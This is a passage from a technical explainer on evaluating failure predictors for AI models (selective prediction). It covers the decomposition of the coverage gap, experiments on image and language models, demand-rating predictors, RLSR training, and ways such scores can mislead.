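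- Statistical noise comes from the limited size of the test set and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- The remaining terms cover imperfect training, changes in the data, uncertainty in the threshold and tied scores.

The printed formula for approximation error should compare the model's chance of being right with the best classifier's chance of being right. It instead compares the model's chance with the chance that the answer is "yes", so a model that correctly answers "no" to a clear-cut question gets the maximum error of 1.

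The terms overlap, so their sum can be much larger than the gap. For separating a weak predictor from unpredictable failures, an exact split follows from the same definitions:

gap = (best possible accuracy − accuracy with the best ranking of the inputs) + ranking error

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model gets 90% of one group of 500 questions right and 50% of another 500, and nothing in the questions shows which ones it will get right within a group. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so a perfect predictor would reach 100% accuracy at 50% coverage. The actual predictor accepts 300 questions from the first group and 200 from the second, for an accuracy of 74%. The best ranking based only on the questions would accept the whole first group and reach 90%. A better predictor could therefore remove 16 points of the 26-point gap between 74% and 100%, but no predictor that sees only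 the questions could be expected to remove the other 10.

This split has no separate term for a weak model. A model that always fails on one recognisable kind of question has a large approximation error, but a good predictor ranks all those questions last, so there is no gap. Low accuracy widens the gap only when the failures are hard to predict or the predictor ranks them badly.

### Experiments on each term

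Rabanser and Papernot varied one cause at a time, mostly with image classifiers. Noisier data widened the gap, in a synthetic task and on photographs that people had labeled differently. Corrupted photographs also widened it, as did tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Larger networks had smaller gaps. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap more than any other method they compared, including temperature scaling. Averaging also changes the answers, so in a grid the ensemble should count as both a new model and a new predictor.

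They also tested two sizes of the language model Gemma 3, with the probability of the first answer word as the predictor score:

| Model and test | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion parameters, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.63 |
| 4 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.65 |

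In these tests, the larger model was more accurate, but its confidence was no better at picking out its errors. The paper concludes that more capacity reduces the gap, and excess AURC does fall. But excess AURC also depends on accuracy, and the normalised score, which can be calculated from the other two columns, is the same or slightly lower for the larger model.

The same experiments sorted MMLU questions from easy to noisy by how much people and language models agreed on them. The smaller model's excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A useless predictor never has an expected excess AURC above 0.37, so the model's confidence helped little on the noisiest questions. Noise may not be the only reason, since questions that cause disagreement can also just be hard.

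An evaluator can check for ranking error by training a second predictor on the model's internal features and seeing whether it forecasts failures better than the first. When Rabanser and Papernot did this, the second predictor added almost nothing on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has more categories, and on a set of car photographs, it beat the model's ordinary confidence but not the ensemble's. Even if the second predictor does no better than the first, another predictor might.

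They suggest different remedies for different terms:

| Term | Remedies | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible noise | Collect several labels per item and correct wrong ones | Truly ambiguous items stay ambiguous |
| Approximation error | Use a larger model, or train it to imitate a stronger one | Pretraining and heavy data augmentation sometimes make selection worse |
| Ranking error | Use an ensemble or a predictor that reads the model's features | Rescaling the scores does little |
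| Statistical noise | Collect more instances for thresholds and tests | The error falls only with the square root of the number |
| Changes in the data | Detect the change, then reweight or retrain | Earlier guarantees no longer apply |
| Tied scores | Keep more digits and avoid grouping scores into bins | Random tie-breaking adds no information |

### What better predictors can achieve

One way to build a better predictor is to use the demand ratings from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2025 preprint that Nature published in 2026. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, which cover demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences, as well as how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A 19th rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. A standard classifier then learns from these ratings to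 predict which questions a given model gets right.

The preprint compared this predictor with two that use the question's text, on 15 language models. These are averages, weighted towards the more accurate models:

| Predictor | AUROC, familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
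| Averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.08 |

On benchmarks left out of its training data, the demand-based predictor reached an AUROC of 0.75 with a calibration error of 0.04, and the other two predictors did much worse. The demand-based predictor's AUROC fell most for models that reason at length, by 0.05 to 0.11.

On familiar tasks, the ratings are better than the fine-tuned model only in calibration, which doesn't affect coverage at ε. They should add more coverage on unfamiliar tasks, where their ranking degrades less than the fine-tuned model's. They are also easier to interpret and take four seconds per model to train on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned model takes 300 hours on a graphics processor.

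Under the same predictor, GPT-4o had the highest AUROC of the 15 models, 0.88, with an accuracy of 71%. OpenAI's o1 had an AUROC of 0.85 and an accuracy of 84%. GPT-4o's failures are slightly easier to identify, but o1 has far fewer of them, so under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, o1 would cover about 89% of questions at ε = 10% and GPT-4o about 65%.

Retraining a predictor on local examples can help even more. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, Khanmohammadi and colleagues raised BICR's guaranteed coverage across all five models from 6.8% to 37.6% by retraining it on half the labels and setting the threshold with the other half. With fewer labels, retraining can reduce coverage because too few are left to set the threshold. With 500 questions, Qwen's coverage was 48.7% when all the labels were used to set the threshold and 5.1% when half were used for retraining. A grid made with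 500 labels could therefore make the retrained predictor look far worse than it is.

### Training a model to be easier to select from

A developer can also change the model. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* introduces RLSR, a training method that rewards a low AURC. The model answers a batch of questions and states its confidence in each answer. The method then ranks the answers by confidence, rewarding correct ones and penalising wrong ones by an amount that grows with their rank, so the most confident error receives the largest penalty.

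The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, trained on factual questions that require several steps:

| Training reward | AURC, familiar questions | AURC, unfamiliar questions | Accuracy on the most confident 10%, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.44 | 46.0% |
| Correct answers | 0.56 | 0.47 | 45.5% |
| Correct answers and calibration | 0.51 | 0.46 | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.41 | 66.0% |

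RLSR was usually about as accurate overall as the other two training methods, so its advantage came mainly from ranking. On familiar questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong, RLSR's average confidence was 0.37 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The difference was 0.06 with the calibration reward and 0.02 with the reward for correct answers alone.

Stated confidence comes from the same network as the answer, so these results alone don't show whether RLSR improved the model or its built-in predictor. In further tests that replaced stated confidence with other scores, the RLSR model had the best AURC or tied for the best with each score. This suggests training made the model easier to select from in general.

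The gains were much smaller at a strict tolerance. On medical exam questions, the trained models were 57% to 59% accurate, and the target was 75% accuracy on accepted questions. RLSR reached 78.9% but accepted only 3.0% of the test questions, while a perfect predictor could have accepted about 77%. RLSR got eight of its 38 accepted questions wrong, so at 95% confidence its true error rate on accepted questions could be as high as about 35%. The calibration-trained model accepted 1.4% and missed the target.

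The paper acknowledges that optimising AURC doesn't guarantee more coverage at any particular error limit, and that coverage at a strict limit can be very low. It suggests training directly for coverage when the limit is known.

### Ways a pair's score can mislead

An easy test set can make any predictor look good, because coverage is 100% when the model's ordinary error rate is within ε. The evaluator should report a constant predictor's coverage beside the real predictor's, and use a stricter ε or harder questions if both are 100%.

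A mixture of very easy and very hard questions has a similar effect. Suppose a model gets 99% of 500 easy questions right and 20% of 500 hard ones. A predictor that knows only which group each question belongs to has an AUROC of 0.91 and covers about 53% of the questions at ε = 5%, although it can't tell successes from failures within either group. Checking AUROC within each subject or difficulty level exposes the problem. The predictor is still useful if real questions have the same mixture, but it won't help a user who has only hard questions. The demand-based results pool 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty, so they need the same check.

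Leaked test items can make either the model or the predictor score too high. A model that saw the answers in training looks more accurate than it is, and a predictor trained on near-copies of the test questions looks better at foreseeing failures than it is. The best check is to test both on questions written after they were trained. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can compare results on common and unusual questions, using a rating such as the one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, although unusual questions may also be harder.

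Related items should stay on the same side of a split. SLAKE has about 12 questions per image, and every test image also appeared in the data used to retrain the predictors and set the thresholds. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated images as the independent units in calculating the guarantee, retrained BICR's coverage across the five models fell from 37.6% to 30.6%, and the original BICR's fell from 6.8% to zero. They note that a split with no shared images would test new images directly.

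A predictor can cost more than the model it screens. In the medical study, BICR and InternalInspector took less time than generating an answer. One prompt-based predictor, which averages the model's confidence over ten rewordings of the question, took about ten times as long as answering. The demand-based predictor is quick to train but needs 18 ratings from a language model for each new question. The relevant figure is the total cost per accepted instance:

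- if the predictor runs before the model: (predictor cost ÷ coverage) + model cost
- if the predictor needs the model's answer: (predictor cost + model cost) ÷ coverage

If a model costs 1 cent per question, its predictor costs 5 cents per question and coverage is 50%, each accepted answer costs 12 cents when the model answers every question, or 11 cents when it answers only the questions the predictor accepts. The evaluator should check whether a stronger model could cover more questions for the same money, and should add the cost of handling rejected questions to both options.

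One predictor may also have more information than another, because it has access to the model's answer as well as the question or was trained on more labelled examples. In the medical study, a simple classifier that used only the question and its category was trained on SLAKE questions, while the original BICR had not been trained on any medical questions. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.786 on SLAKE, compared with 0.695 for BICR. After retraining on the same labels, BICR reached 0.835, and its guaranteed coverage was 37.6%, compared with 13.3% for the classifier. An evaluator should list each predictor's inputs and number of training labels, compare predictors that had the same information, and include a question-only classifier as a baseline.
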